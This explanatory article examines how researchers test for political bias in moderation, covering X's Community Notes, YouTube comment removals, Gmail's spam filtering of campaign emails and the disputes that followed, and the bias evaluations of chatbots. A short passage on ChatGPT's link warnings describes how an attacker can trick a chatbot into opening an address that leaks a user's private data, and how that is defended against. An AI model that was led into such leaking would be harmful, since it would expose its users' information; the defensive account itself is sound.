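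Twitter, now called X, has since handed much of its fact-checking to its users. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If a note gets enough support from people who usually disagree, X displays it under the post. A note is a much milder sanction than suspension because the post stays up. X publishes all the notes and ratings, so researchers can study each decision.

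Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, set out the formula that X uses to predict each rating:

predicted rating = baseline + note's general helpfulness + rater's leniency + (note's viewpoint × rater's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. X never asks volunteers for their politics. Its algorithm estimates the helpfulness, leniency and viewpoint values that best fit all the ratings, then accepts the notes with the highest general helpfulness.

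Suppose two camps of equally lenient raters have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the baseline is 0.5. Both camps rate note A helpful. The best fit gives it a general helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0, so the predicted rating is 1 for everyone. Only the +1 camp rates note B helpful. Its best fit is a general helpfulness of 0 and a viewpoint of 0.5, which predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the +1 camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the other. Note B's general helpfulness would still be 0 even if 90% of the raters belonged to the +1 camp, so a majority on one side can't get a note accepted by outvoting the other. (The real algorithm also shrinks its estimates toward zero when there are few ratings.)

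In the United States, these viewpoints closely match the left-right divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a viewpoint on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had one on the other side.

### More accepted notes on Republican posts

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used this system to compare the parties without relying on professional fact-checkers. They examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and estimated the political identity of each post's author.

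| | On Republicans' posts | On Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed notes | about 131,100 (60%) | about 87,200 (40%) |
| Accepted notes | 13,658 (70%) | 5,911 (30%) |
| Share of proposed notes that X accepted | 10.41% | 6.78% |

Republicans' posts had 2.3 times as many accepted notes. The imbalance was largest on health, where 82% of accepted notes were on Republicans' posts, and smallest on the economy, where 64% were.

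Renault and colleagues considered whether Republicans simply post more than Democrats. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", Democrats posted more, although the gap had narrowed since Elon Musk bought the platform. The researchers conclude that Republicans share more misleading content and that biased raters can't explain the difference.

They also consider whether most volunteers are Democrats who target Republicans. They argue that this could explain the 60% share of proposed notes, but that requiring agreement from both sides should then reduce the imbalance among accepted notes. Instead, the share rose to 70%.

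### The acceptance rates as an outcome test

The two acceptance rates can serve as an outcome test, which compares how often flags prove correct in each group. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea for lending. If banks hold minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers they accept should default less often than others. Bias in flagging would instead mean a lower standard, so if volunteers propose notes on Republicans' posts with weaker justification, more of those notes should fail.

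Notes on Republicans' posts succeeded more often. Taken at face value, the test suggests that volunteers were too quick to flag Democrats, not Republicans. X accepted only 13 of the 1,011 notes that volunteers proposed on President Biden's posts, but his account doesn't explain the overall gap. Excluding it would raise the acceptance rate for notes on Democrats' posts only from 6.78% to 6.84%.

But an outcome test can mislead because it compares averages, while bias concerns the standard a post must meet before someone flags it. The table below shows three invented situations, each with 1,000 noted posts per party. The percentages are the chances that X accepts the note.

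| Volunteers' standard | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both | 800 posts at 6%, 200 at 28% | 950 posts at 6%, 50 at 22% |
| Harsher on Republicans | 600 posts at 4%, 400 at 20% | 950 posts at 6%, 50 at 22% |
| Harsher on Democrats | 800 posts at 6%, 200 at 28% | 800 posts at 4%, 200 at 18% |

In all three situations, X accepts 104 of the notes on Republicans' posts and 68 of those on Democrats' posts, which is almost exactly what Renault and colleagues found. In the first, volunteers flag any post whose note has at least a 6% chance of being accepted, whichever party wrote the post. The average acceptance rate is higher for notes on Republicans' posts only because more of their posts are clearly misleading. In the second, volunteers flag Republicans' posts when the note has at least a 4% chance, but require at least 6% for Democrats' posts. The volunteers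 are biased against Republicans in this case, but X still accepts notes on Republicans' posts more often.

The average flag can look very different from the marginal one, which only just met the standard. Economists call this infra-marginality. A better test would compare the marginal flags in each group. The public data might allow a rough version of this test, because volunteers can also write notes arguing that a post needs no correction. An auditor could compare the parties' acceptance rates on only the posts where volunteers disagreed about whether a correction was needed.

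The test also needs a trustworthy outcome. Of the notes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied worldwide, X accepted 11.97%, and volunteers from different sides agreed that 2.81% were unhelpful. The other 85.22% never received a verdict. Volunteers therefore jointly rejected few of the notes that X didn't accept, and an unaccepted note may well be correct. If notes on Democrats' posts are more likely to be left without a verdict because people disagree along party lines, a lower acceptance rate doesn't mean that those notes were weaker.

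### Which posts get a note

The agreement rule can block bad notes, but it can't correct for misleading posts that nobody wrote notes on. Suppose each party publishes 1,000 equally misleading posts, and volunteers write notes on 600 of the Republicans' posts but only 300 of the Democrats'. If X accepts the same share of notes for each party, Republicans' posts will have twice as many accepted notes, even though both parties misled people equally often.

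Volunteers' politics could realistically affect which posts get flagged. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) cites earlier research showing that volunteers disproportionately flag the other side's posts. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small group of very active volunteers, who are selective about what they rate and substantially more polarized, supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings. X doesn't publish the volunteers' politics, so outsiders can't easily tell whether one side has more people looking for errors.

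The increase from 60% to 70% is evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which Democrats write large numbers of baseless notes about Republicans. But volunteers could still be writing sound notes about Republicans while overlooking similar posts by Democrats.

The comparison with all posts on X is also too broad, because a misleading post that nobody sees probably won't get a note. Proposed notes are concentrated on a few prominent accounts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that 1,000 accounts received 35.8% of them, and Musk's alone received more than 19,000. If Republicans' posts reached more people during the study period, they would have attracted more notes even if Democrats posted more often. A fairer comparison would use each party's share of views.

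### How researchers infer party

X doesn't record its users' party, so Renault and colleagues estimated it in three ways. Two relied on the political accounts a person follows. For the third, GPT-4o mini read up to 500 of the person's recent posts when the first two disagreed or one was missing. The researchers kept only people for whom two methods agreed.

Random mistakes in these labels would make the parties look more alike, so they would tend to shrink the gap. It would be a more serious problem if a language model labeled people as Republicans because their posts were misleading. The same posts would then determine both the party label and the number of notes, which would create a correlation between them. This can't explain the whole result, because a gap remains when the researchers assign party labels using only the accounts people follow. Republicans' posts then have 1.7 or 2.1 times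 as many accepted notes as Democrats' posts, depending on the method, instead of 2.3.

Deleted posts could also distort the comparison. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap among US posts with proposed notes, where 12.9% of those by right-leaning authors and 8.3% of those by left-leaning authors had an accepted note. But they could only study posts that were still online when they collected the data. By then, authors had deleted 33.4% of posts with accepted notes worldwide, and 15.1% of posts whose notes X had not accepted. If left-leaning authors were quicker to delete a post after a correction, the share of their posts with an accepted note would look too low.

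The difference in deletions would have to be large to explain the whole gap. Suppose the true acceptance rates were equal, and both sides deleted their other posts equally often. If right-leaning authors deleted 25% of their posts with accepted notes, left-leaning authors would need to have deleted about 54% of theirs. That is possible, but a smaller difference that explains part of the gap seems more likely. Renault and colleagues may face the same problem, because the public data identify each post only by a number, so researchers have to look up its author separately.

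### Polarizing posts get fewer notes

Requiring agreement across viewpoints can block accurate notes on issues that divide people along party lines, because those notes may not get support from both sides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this by comparing election notes with all notes during four recent campaigns.

| Election | Election notes that X accepted | All notes that X accepted in the same period |
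|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X accepted 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Election notes may be accepted less often partly because they are worse, since volunteers often write them to argue with opponents. But the formula would hold back polarizing notes even if they were all accurate.

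Acceptance rates that vary by subject can skew the comparison between parties, because their posts may attract notes on different subjects. Suppose X accepts 7% of election notes and 15% of other notes, regardless of the party of the post's author. If elections account for 80% of the notes on Democrats' posts and 20% of those on Republicans' posts, the overall acceptance rate will be 8.6% for Democrats and 13.4% for Republicans, even though X treats both parties the same on each subject.

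Renault and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for topic and for the author's follower count, verified status and number of posts. After these adjustments, the odds of acceptance were still 63% higher for notes on Republicans' posts. But the topics were broad, such as "politics" and "health", and a note on an election result may face much more partisan resistance than one on a minor bill.

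Accepted notes are better evidence about individual posts than about parties. When people who usually disagree both call a note helpful, the post probably was misleading. But so many misleading posts never get an accepted note that the 2.3 ratio can't measure how much more misinformation one party shares. Still, the ratio comes from a system that doesn't depend on professional fact-checkers, so it is hard to blame the gap in sanctions entirely on them.

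### YouTube comments before and after matching

Another approach is to compare content that differs only in its politics. For *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) collected 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos in January 2018 and checked in June which ones had disappeared. They classified each comment by the political lean of the video's channel, based on whether Democrats or Republicans shared the channel's website more. A liberal arguing under a conservative video would therefore count as right-leaning.

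Under right-leaning videos, 4.20% of comments had disappeared, compared with 2.35% under left-leaning videos. But the right-leaning videos attracted more swearing and more dislikes, and fact-checkers had rated more of them false.

To account for these differences, the researchers estimated each comment's propensity score, which is the chance that it appeared under a right-leaning video given its other measured features. They then compared each comment with the two comments from the other side that had the closest scores. After matching, the removal rates were 2.52% for comments under right-leaning videos and 2.51% for those under left-leaning ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.17 to 0.16 percentage points, so any average bias that remained after matching was probably small.

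The same method did find other differences. The estimated removal rate was 3.57% under videos from strongly partisan channels and 2.36% under those from more central ones. Under false videos it was 3.32%, compared with 1.17% under true ones.

The researchers couldn't tell whether YouTube's software, one of its moderators, the video's owner or the commenter had removed a comment. They simulated random self-deletion at rates of up to 50% and still found no significant gap between left and right. But video owners may not delete comments at random. A conservative channel that removed liberal criticism would increase the removal rate under right-leaning videos without any action by YouTube.

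The result was less stable when the researchers changed how they classified channels. Excluding channels with only a slight political lean produced differences in both directions. Lowering the cut-off for "extreme" produced a statistically significant gap of 0.37 percentage points. They call this gap practically unimportant, but it is roughly 15% of the removal rate, which was about 2.5%.

### When a control hides the bias

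A follow-up paper, *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2020), describes the matched features as "justifiable" reasons for removing a comment. The unmatched comparison requires equal removal rates for left and right, while the matched one allows a difference if the justifiable features explain it. Whether the matched comparison is a fair test of bias therefore depends on which features are in fact justifiable reasons for removal.

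Swearing is one of the easier cases because the category includes slurs, and YouTube bans hate speech. But the word list also included ordinary profanity, which the rules may treat differently from slurs.

Extremeness is harder to justify as a control. The researchers called a channel extreme if one party's supporters shared its website much more than the other's, which measures the audience rather than the content of the videos. Suppose YouTube removes 4% of comments under extreme videos and 2% under others. If 80% of comments on the right and 20% on the left appear under extreme videos, the removal rates are 3.6% and 2.4%. Matching on extremeness removes this gap. But if the only thing wrong with the "extreme" channels is that few Democrats share them, matching hides a penalty for being popular with one party.

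Dislikes raise a similar problem. A video with many dislikes may contain something objectionable, or people who oppose its politics may have organized to dislike it and report its comments. In the second case, the reports are part of the unfair treatment, and matching on dislikes would remove evidence of it.

The choice of word categories is the most questionable. Jiang and colleagues selected eight categories because they predicted removal, not because YouTube's rules prohibited them. One category includes "lie", "propaganda" and "bias". If moderators were removing comments for accusing the media of bias, and conservatives made that accusation more often, matching on those words would hide the moderators' bias.

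Using fact-checkers' verdicts assumes that the verdicts are fair. The researchers tested how much this matters by changing the verdicts as if fact-checkers had been too harsh on one side. Assuming a slight bias didn't change the conclusion. But when they assumed a bias against the right so strong that even "half true" conservative videos should have counted as true, YouTube's moderation also appeared biased against the right. The simulation shows how much the result depends on fact-checkers, but it doesn't show that they have such a bias. Even a correct verdict on a video is weak evidence about the comments under it, since some of them may be pointing out the falsehood.

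An auditor who didn't match comments on these features would blame YouTube for differences in removal that come from real differences in hate speech. The auditor could start by matching on features that the platform's written rules prohibit, measured without knowing the commenter's politics, and then add the disputed features one at a time to see which makes the gap disappear. If matching on slurs alone removed the gap, there would be little left to argue about. If the gap disappeared only after matching on extremeness, the disagreement would be about whether extremeness is a fair reason to remove a comment.

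### What different groups had removed

Removal totals, whether equal or unequal across groups, also don't show what kinds of posts a platform removes. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed social media users about posts and accounts that platforms had taken down. Conservative, transgender and Black participants all reported more removals than other participants, but the three groups described different kinds of removed content.

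- Conservative participants reported losing posts that platforms considered offensive, hateful, sexual or misleading, including posts about Covid-19.
- Transgender participants often lost posts that platforms had labeled as adult content even though they followed the rules. Others concerned transgender or queer issues, or criticized a dominant group such as men or white people.
- Black participants often lost posts about racism or racial justice.

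Haimson and colleagues conclude that the conservative participants' removals were often consistent with platform rules, while many removals in the other two groups involved permitted content or gray areas. This comparison is close to an outcome test because it considers whether the removals were justified. Removal rates alone can't show this, since two groups with the same rate can lose very different numbers of harmless posts.

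The evidence is weaker than an outcome test because it relies on people's accounts of posts that the researchers usually couldn't see. People may forget removals they consider fair, or describe a post more favorably than a moderator would. Deciding whether a removal followed the rules also takes judgment. A stronger study would recover the removed posts and have supporters of both parties review them blind.

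## Campaign fundraising links in spam filters and ChatGPT

Email accounts keep rejected messages in a spam folder, where researchers can examine them, but researchers can rarely see the posts a platform has removed. During the 2020 US election campaign, computer scientists at North Carolina State University used spam folders to compare how three email services treated emails from the two parties. Their study started a dispute that led to a campaign-finance complaint, a lawsuit and a test of fundraising links. In 2026 a similar complaint arose about ChatGPT.

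### The 2020 study of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo

Iqbal, Khan and colleagues created 102 email accounts, 34 on each service, for *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022). They signed the accounts up for emails from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. They left every email untouched in 22 accounts on each service to see what the filters did before learning anything about the user.

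In those accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam. Outlook's rates were 95.8% for Democratic emails and 75.4% for Republican ones, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails.

The opposite leans count against two simple explanations. If Republican emails were more like spam by any reasonable standard, Outlook and Yahoo should have rejected more of them too. If technology companies in general were suppressing Republicans, those two services should not have rejected Democratic emails more often. The cause must lie at least partly in something that differs between the services, such as their rules, their records on each sender or their users. One possibility, which the study didn't test, is that people are quicker to report the other party's emails as spam.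 The same neutral software would then reject more Republican emails on a service with mostly Democratic users, and the reverse on a service with mostly Republican users.

The study's small sample is a minor weakness, although Google objected that 34 accounts are very few for a service with 1.5 billion users. Each filter's results varied little across its 22 untouched accounts, and a gap of 59 points is far too large to be chance variation between accounts. The more serious problem is that the parties' emails came from different senders.

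### Similar emails from different senders

Iqbal and colleagues tested whether the emails' content explained the gap. They used propensity score matching, the method from the YouTube study, to compare similar Republican and Democratic emails. They matched the emails on ten features of form, such as length, capital letters and number of links, and then separately on vocabulary in six subject areas, such as fundraising and political issues. In Gmail, a gap of more than 40 points remained in every comparison.

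The gap narrowed most for emails about campaign events and political issues. Gmail had sent almost all Republican emails about Lindsey Graham or the "radical left" to spam, but matching left out most of these emails because few Democratic emails covered the same topics. If Gmail was penalizing the phrase "radical left", the matched comparison would have hidden that political penalty.

The matching also ignored who sent each email. The researchers reasoned that both parties used large marketing companies, whose servers a filter was unlikely to block. But filters can also use other information about senders, and Google (2022) lists several kinds that the study did not examine. Gmail considers the sender's domain (the name in a web or email address), the network address of the sending server, and whether the sender has set up authentication, which helps prove that an email comes from the domain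 it names. It also learns from other users' spam reports. If Republican campaigns had worse records on these measures, a filter could be right to treat two emails with nearly identical text differently.

The researchers acknowledged much of this. They could not see how long each campaign had been sending emails or how many people outside the study had reported them. They also wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the services were deliberately trying to influence voters. The study is strong evidence that Gmail treated the parties' emails very differently in those months, but it provides only weak evidence about the cause.

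### What users could change

The researchers used another 12 accounts on each service to test whether users' actions affected the filters, trying a different action in each of three groups of four. Reading every email made almost no difference on any service. The other two actions had large effects in Gmail.

| What the researchers did with the Gmail accounts | Democratic emails sent to spam | Republican emails sent to spam |
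|---|---|---|
| Left every email alone | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Repeatedly moved every inbox email to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Repeatedly moved every spam email to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

A Gmail user who wanted Republican emails could therefore get nearly all of them, but only by moving emails out of the spam folder. Someone who never looked there would not know what was missing. Outlook's filtering hardly changed when the researchers moved emails out of spam, so its users had less control.

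The results also show how sensitive Gmail's filter is to feedback. If it responds to users in general as readily as it did to these accounts, a modest difference in how often people report each party's emails could cause a large difference in how many reach the inbox. Political opponents could also skew the feedback by signing up for a campaign's emails and reporting them all, much as organized dislikes could distort the evidence about YouTube comments.

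### Changing only the fundraising link

In August 2025 the New York Post reported a complaint from Targeted Victory, which Ha (2025), in *FTC chair warns Google about Gmail’s ‘partisan’ spam filters*, describes as a consulting firm that has worked with the Republican National Committee (RNC). The firm complained that Gmail penalized links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, but not links to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. According to Particle.news' *FTC Warns Google Over Alleged Partisan Gmail Spam Filtering*, tests found that otherwise identical emails went to spam with a WinRed link and reached the inbox with an ActBlue link.

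This is an identity swap in which the link is the only sign of party. However, the published summary gives no sample size, and one pair of emails would prove much less than 500 pairs sent to many accounts. Better evidence comes from Google's support staff, who reportedly told the firm in July 2025 that Gmail treated WinRed links as "suspicious" and showed a red warning banner on them.

So the link probably affected how Gmail handled the emails. But WinRed and ActBlue differ in more than party, and the test can't separate the effect of their politics from the effect of their records as senders.

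To separate political bias from domain reputation, a tester could send the same email with two other links, one to a shop whose domain has as bad a record as WinRed's and one to a new Republican donation page with no record. If Gmail sent the shop version to spam and delivered the Republican one to the inbox, reputation would be the likely cause. The opposite result would be strong evidence of political bias. The tester could also put the WinRed link in an email attacking Republicans to see whether it still went to spam.

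### The evidence from spam specialists

Two people who track spam for a living told Krebs on Security (2025), a computer security news site, that WinRed's record is worse than ActBlue's. Atro Tossavainen co-founded Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that runs spamtraps, which are email addresses that nobody uses to communicate or sign up for anything. A sender whose email reaches one has usually collected addresses from the internet or bought a list. Tossavainen said that WinRed's emails hit his traps far more often than ActBlue's. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs SURBL, said that his traps showed the same pattern. SURBL is a blocklist, a shared list of domains that have appeared in unwanted emails, which other companies use in their filters.

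Dijkxhoorn said that WinRed's domain lost its reputation because the emails ended up in traps, and that the content of the emails was irrelevant. He also said that WinRed asked about its listing, and that when he offered likely causes, it replied only that SURBL was interfering with US elections. WinRed did not answer the site's request for comment.

Spamtraps are useful evidence here because, unlike users' spam reports, they don't depend on anyone's opinion of Republicans. But the published comparison counts total hits, and a platform that sends twice as many emails will get twice as many hits from equally good lists. The share of each platform's emails that reached a trap would be a fairer measure.

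Koli-Lõks' graph shows WinRed's hits rising nearly fourfold in the last week of July 2025, but the support email about "suspicious" links dates from July 22, so that surge can't have caused the warning. WinRed's longer record might have caused it, since Dijkxhoorn described its sending as consistently more aggressive than ActBlue's. Neither specialist works for Google, though, and nobody has shown which blocklists, if any, Gmail relied on.

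The article wrongly attributes the 2022 study to political consultants, when computer scientists wrote it, and calls it "debunked", which is too strong. These mistakes don't affect what the two specialists reported from their own data.

### How both sides can be right

The link test and the spamtrap data are compatible, though they seem to support opposite sides. A domain's reputation depends on how all its users behave, and a filter applies that reputation to every email containing a link to the domain. If some campaigns send WinRed links to bought lists, their emails hit spamtraps and annoy people, and the domain's reputation falls. An email from a careful campaign to a willing subscriber then goes to spam because it contains the same link.

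Suppose 40% of emails with a WinRed link are unwanted, compared with 10% of those with an ActBlue link. An email arrives with urgent wording that is twice as common in unwanted emails as in wanted ones. With the WinRed link, the odds that it is unwanted are 40/60 × 2 = 1.33, or a 57% chance. With the ActBlue link, they are 10/90 × 2 = 0.22, or an 18% chance. A filter that rejects anything above 50% will send the email to spam with the WinRed link and to the inbox with the ActBlue link, even though party isn't one of its inputs. Recipients will have wanted 43% of the WinRed emails it rejects for this wording.

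By the earlier account of proxies, this filter doesn't use the link as a stand-in for party. The link predicts unwanted emails because of how senders have used it, not because they are Republicans. But the burden still falls on one party, because the Trump campaign, the RNC and both of the party's congressional committees support WinRed. A bad reputation for the link therefore spreads across Republican fundraising more widely than one campaign's would, and careful campaigns can't repair it by themselves. The penalty may also sustain itself, since people can't show interest in emails they never see.

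A finer measure of reputation would reduce the harm to careful senders. Google says its filter considers subdomains, the part of a web address before the main name. If WinRed gave each campaign its own subdomain, and the filter gave subdomains enough weight, Gmail could penalize one campaign for its mailing lists without penalizing the others. WinRed could also refuse to serve campaigns that buy lists.

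Reputation may not explain the whole difference. A filter could penalize a domain for its conduct and penalize it further for its politics, and only a comparison like the one with the shop's link could rule that out.

The 2025 evidence also doesn't apply to the 2020 study, which covered emails from candidates rather than links to one platform. WinRed's sending habits in 2025 can't explain why Outlook and Yahoo filtered Democrats' emails more heavily five years earlier.

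### The campaign-finance complaint

Three Republican Party committees cited the 2022 study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). US law bars corporations from contributing to federal candidates, and the committees argued that Gmail's filter was an illegal contribution to Joe Biden and other Democrats.

In January 2023 the commission voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe Google had made such a contribution. The legal analysis that Blumberg (2023) sent the committees in *MUR 7991* depends on Google's purpose. A service counts as a contribution only if a company provides it to influence an election, and the commission found it credible that Google filters spam for commercial reasons. According to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *As Expected, FEC Easily Tosses Out GOP’s Whiny Complaint About Google*, a benefit to one side would not make the filter a contribution, even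 if the study was sound and the filter did affect the parties differently. The commission therefore didn't decide whether the filter was fair.

Doyle reported in *Google Can Alter Spam Filter for Political Emails, FEC Decides* that the FEC had also allowed Google to try a program that eased spam filtering for political emails and left more of the sorting to users. Techdirt, which is scathing about the complaint, says no Republicans joined the program. If so, they passed up a way to reach more inboxes, but that doesn't show that the ordinary filter treated them fairly.

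### The RNC's lawsuit

In October 2022 the RNC sued Google, alleging that Gmail had diverted RNC emails to spam for a short period at the end of each month from February to September of that year. The end of the month was when the RNC raised the most money.

The RNC had some evidence that the 2020 study lacked. *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, summarizes the RNC's claim that Gmail stopped diverting its emails to spam once it sued, though it sent even more of them before the November election. The RNC also said that it had targeted people who had recently engaged with its emails, and that its spam rate was within the suggested limits according to Google's own data. Courthouse News reported that the RNC's lawyer later told the appeals court that no other email provider had diverted the emails this way.

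Iqbal and colleagues had found that Gmail rejected a larger share of campaign emails in busier weeks. Higher volume could therefore explain why emails were diverted to spam at the end of a month, but not why they weren't in the busiest weeks of the campaign. Google replied that many users were marking the RNC's emails as spam. That could be true even with a low spam rate, because if 0.1% of 10 million recipients report an email, Google receives 10,000 reports. Daily records of complaints and filter scores around each month's end could show whether complaints rose before the diversions began.

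No court weighed such records. District Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the suit in August 2023 and permanently dismissed an amended version in July 2024. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns Google Over Allegedly Partisan Spam Filters*, he ruled that California's civil rights law doesn't cover discrimination by political affiliation, and that email providers are not common carriers, which are businesses, such as railways, that must serve everyone.

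In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*. The three judges held that the RNC could not use the civil rights law because it was not a Gmail user and had not tried to become one. Its common-carrier claim failed for a similar reason, since Google provides spam filtering to its own users. The judges also worried that making Google liable to senders would discourage useful filtering. They refused an injunction because the RNC itself said that the diversions had stopped suddenly in October 2022, which it had offered as a sign of deliberate bias.

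At this stage a court asks only whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break the law. The ruling means the RNC had no legal claim even if its allegations were true. It doesn't establish that Gmail's filter was neutral, and the court left open whether California's civil rights law protects political affiliation.

### The Federal Trade Commission's letter

While the appeal was pending, Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman who had also demanded NewsGuard's records, wrote to Google's parent company in a letter dated August 28, 2025. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), he warned that partisan filtering could be an unfair or deceptive practice and might lead to an investigation. He cited the New York Post's report, complaints (including one from Republican campaign committees), and the RNC's lawsuit.

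These add up to less than three independent pieces of evidence. The lawsuit and the committees' comments are accusations by interested parties, and the news report relied on a memo from a firm that works for Republicans. Reason (2025) quotes the antitrust scholar Daniel Gilman's point that an appeal proves only that someone appealed. The support email about "suspicious" links is the strongest evidence, but reputation could explain it.

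A difference in spam rates also wouldn't be enough to prove the charge. Under the legal test in Ferguson's letter, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial harm, consumers can't reasonably avoid that harm, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Google could cite the 2022 study to argue that users can recover the emails they want. Ferguson could answer that people can't be expected to search their spam folders for messages they don't know about.

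Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted that the letter did not announce an investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have followed. The letter also made no findings about how the filter works.

### ChatGPT's warnings about WinRed

ChatGPT showed a similar difference in March 2026, when it warned users that links to WinRed might be unsafe but did not warn them about similar ActBlue links. OpenAI called this a technical glitch, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns*, an entry in a database of AI incidents.

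OpenAI had described how such warnings work two months earlier, in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). They are meant to prevent data theft rather than fraud. An attacker can trick a chatbot into opening a web address that contains a user's private information, which the site's owner can then read. ChatGPT therefore checks whether the exact address appears in an independent index of public web pages, because an address that is already public probably doesn't contain private information. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT may look for another site or show a warning headed "Check this link is safe".

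OpenAI deliberately chose not to have this system judge whether a site seems reputable. If the WinRed warnings came from it, they were not a judgment of WinRed's honesty or its emails, though a donor who saw one could hardly have known that. The spamtrap evidence would then be irrelevant to the warnings, even though the pattern looks the same as Gmail's.

The warnings may also have appeared without any malfunction. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* explains that some sites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and that ChatGPT then asks for confirmation on all their links. If WinRed had made this request and ActBlue had not, WinRed's own settings would explain the warnings.

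| Possible cause | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| A fault in the index | WinRed allowed cataloguing, but its pages were missing. Unrelated sites affected by the same fault also got warnings. |
| WinRed opted out | Its site told OpenAI's crawler to stay away, and every WinRed link got a warning. |
| Links with individual codes | Long donation links got warnings but WinRed's home page did not. Similar ActBlue links also got them. |
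| A rule or score against WinRed | WinRed links got warnings even when their exact addresses were in the index. |

Outsiders could check some of this. Sites usually publish their instructions to crawlers in a file, and web archives often keep old copies, so anyone can look for what WinRed and ActBlue allowed in March 2026. A researcher could also test many addresses from both platforms and from non-political donation sites. Those tests might not reproduce the fault, though, because OpenAI may have changed the index or the rules since then.

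Only OpenAI's records could confirm its explanation. They would need to show which WinRed and ActBlue addresses were in the index when the warnings appeared, the reason the system recorded for each warning, and what engineers changed to stop them. If engineers repaired the index and the warnings disappeared from WinRed and unrelated sites at the same time, that would be good evidence of a technical fault. If they only added WinRed to a list of exceptions, the end of the warnings would not be evidence of any particular cause.

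By itself, the one-sided result is weak evidence of bias. Each party has one main fundraising platform, so a fault that affects only one platform will look partisan even if it is random.

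## What developers disclose, and what an outsider would need

Outsiders lack the records that would settle most disputes about safety models, as with ChatGPT's warnings about WinRed. AI companies publish some tests of political bias, but these cover what chatbots write, not the reward models and moderation classifiers behind them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, written from different political positions. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the most conservative calls immigration an invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's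 view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Emotionally charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias.

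That estimate covers all responses, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses is probably higher. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. The overall bias score also doesn't show which side a chatbot favors. A chatbot that favored liberals in every biased answer could get the same score as one that favored each side in half of them.

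Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares a chatbot's answers to paired prompts. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that the law weakens it. A chatbot is even-handed if it answers both in equal depth. The test separately scores refusals and whether the chatbot acknowledges opposing views. It has 1,350 pairs, according to *Anthropic releases new evaluation showing Claude’s political even-handedness*.

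Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A score of 95% means the grader judged about 68 of the 1,350 pairs uneven. The score would be the same whether all 68 favored the left or half favored each side. But Anthropic has published the prompts and the method, so an outsider can rerun the test and count how many uneven pairs favor each side.

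The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the comparison. To check its grades, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4's even-handedness, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score, the lowest in the ranking, therefore depends most on the choice of grader.

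Anthropic has continued to run the test, and its *Election safeguards update* gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A system card is the technical report a company publishes with a new model. One of Anthropic's system cards from 2026 has a section on political even-handedness and also reports how the model handles harmless requests. Splitting the results for harmless requests by the political lean of the request would give something close to a false positive rate for each side.

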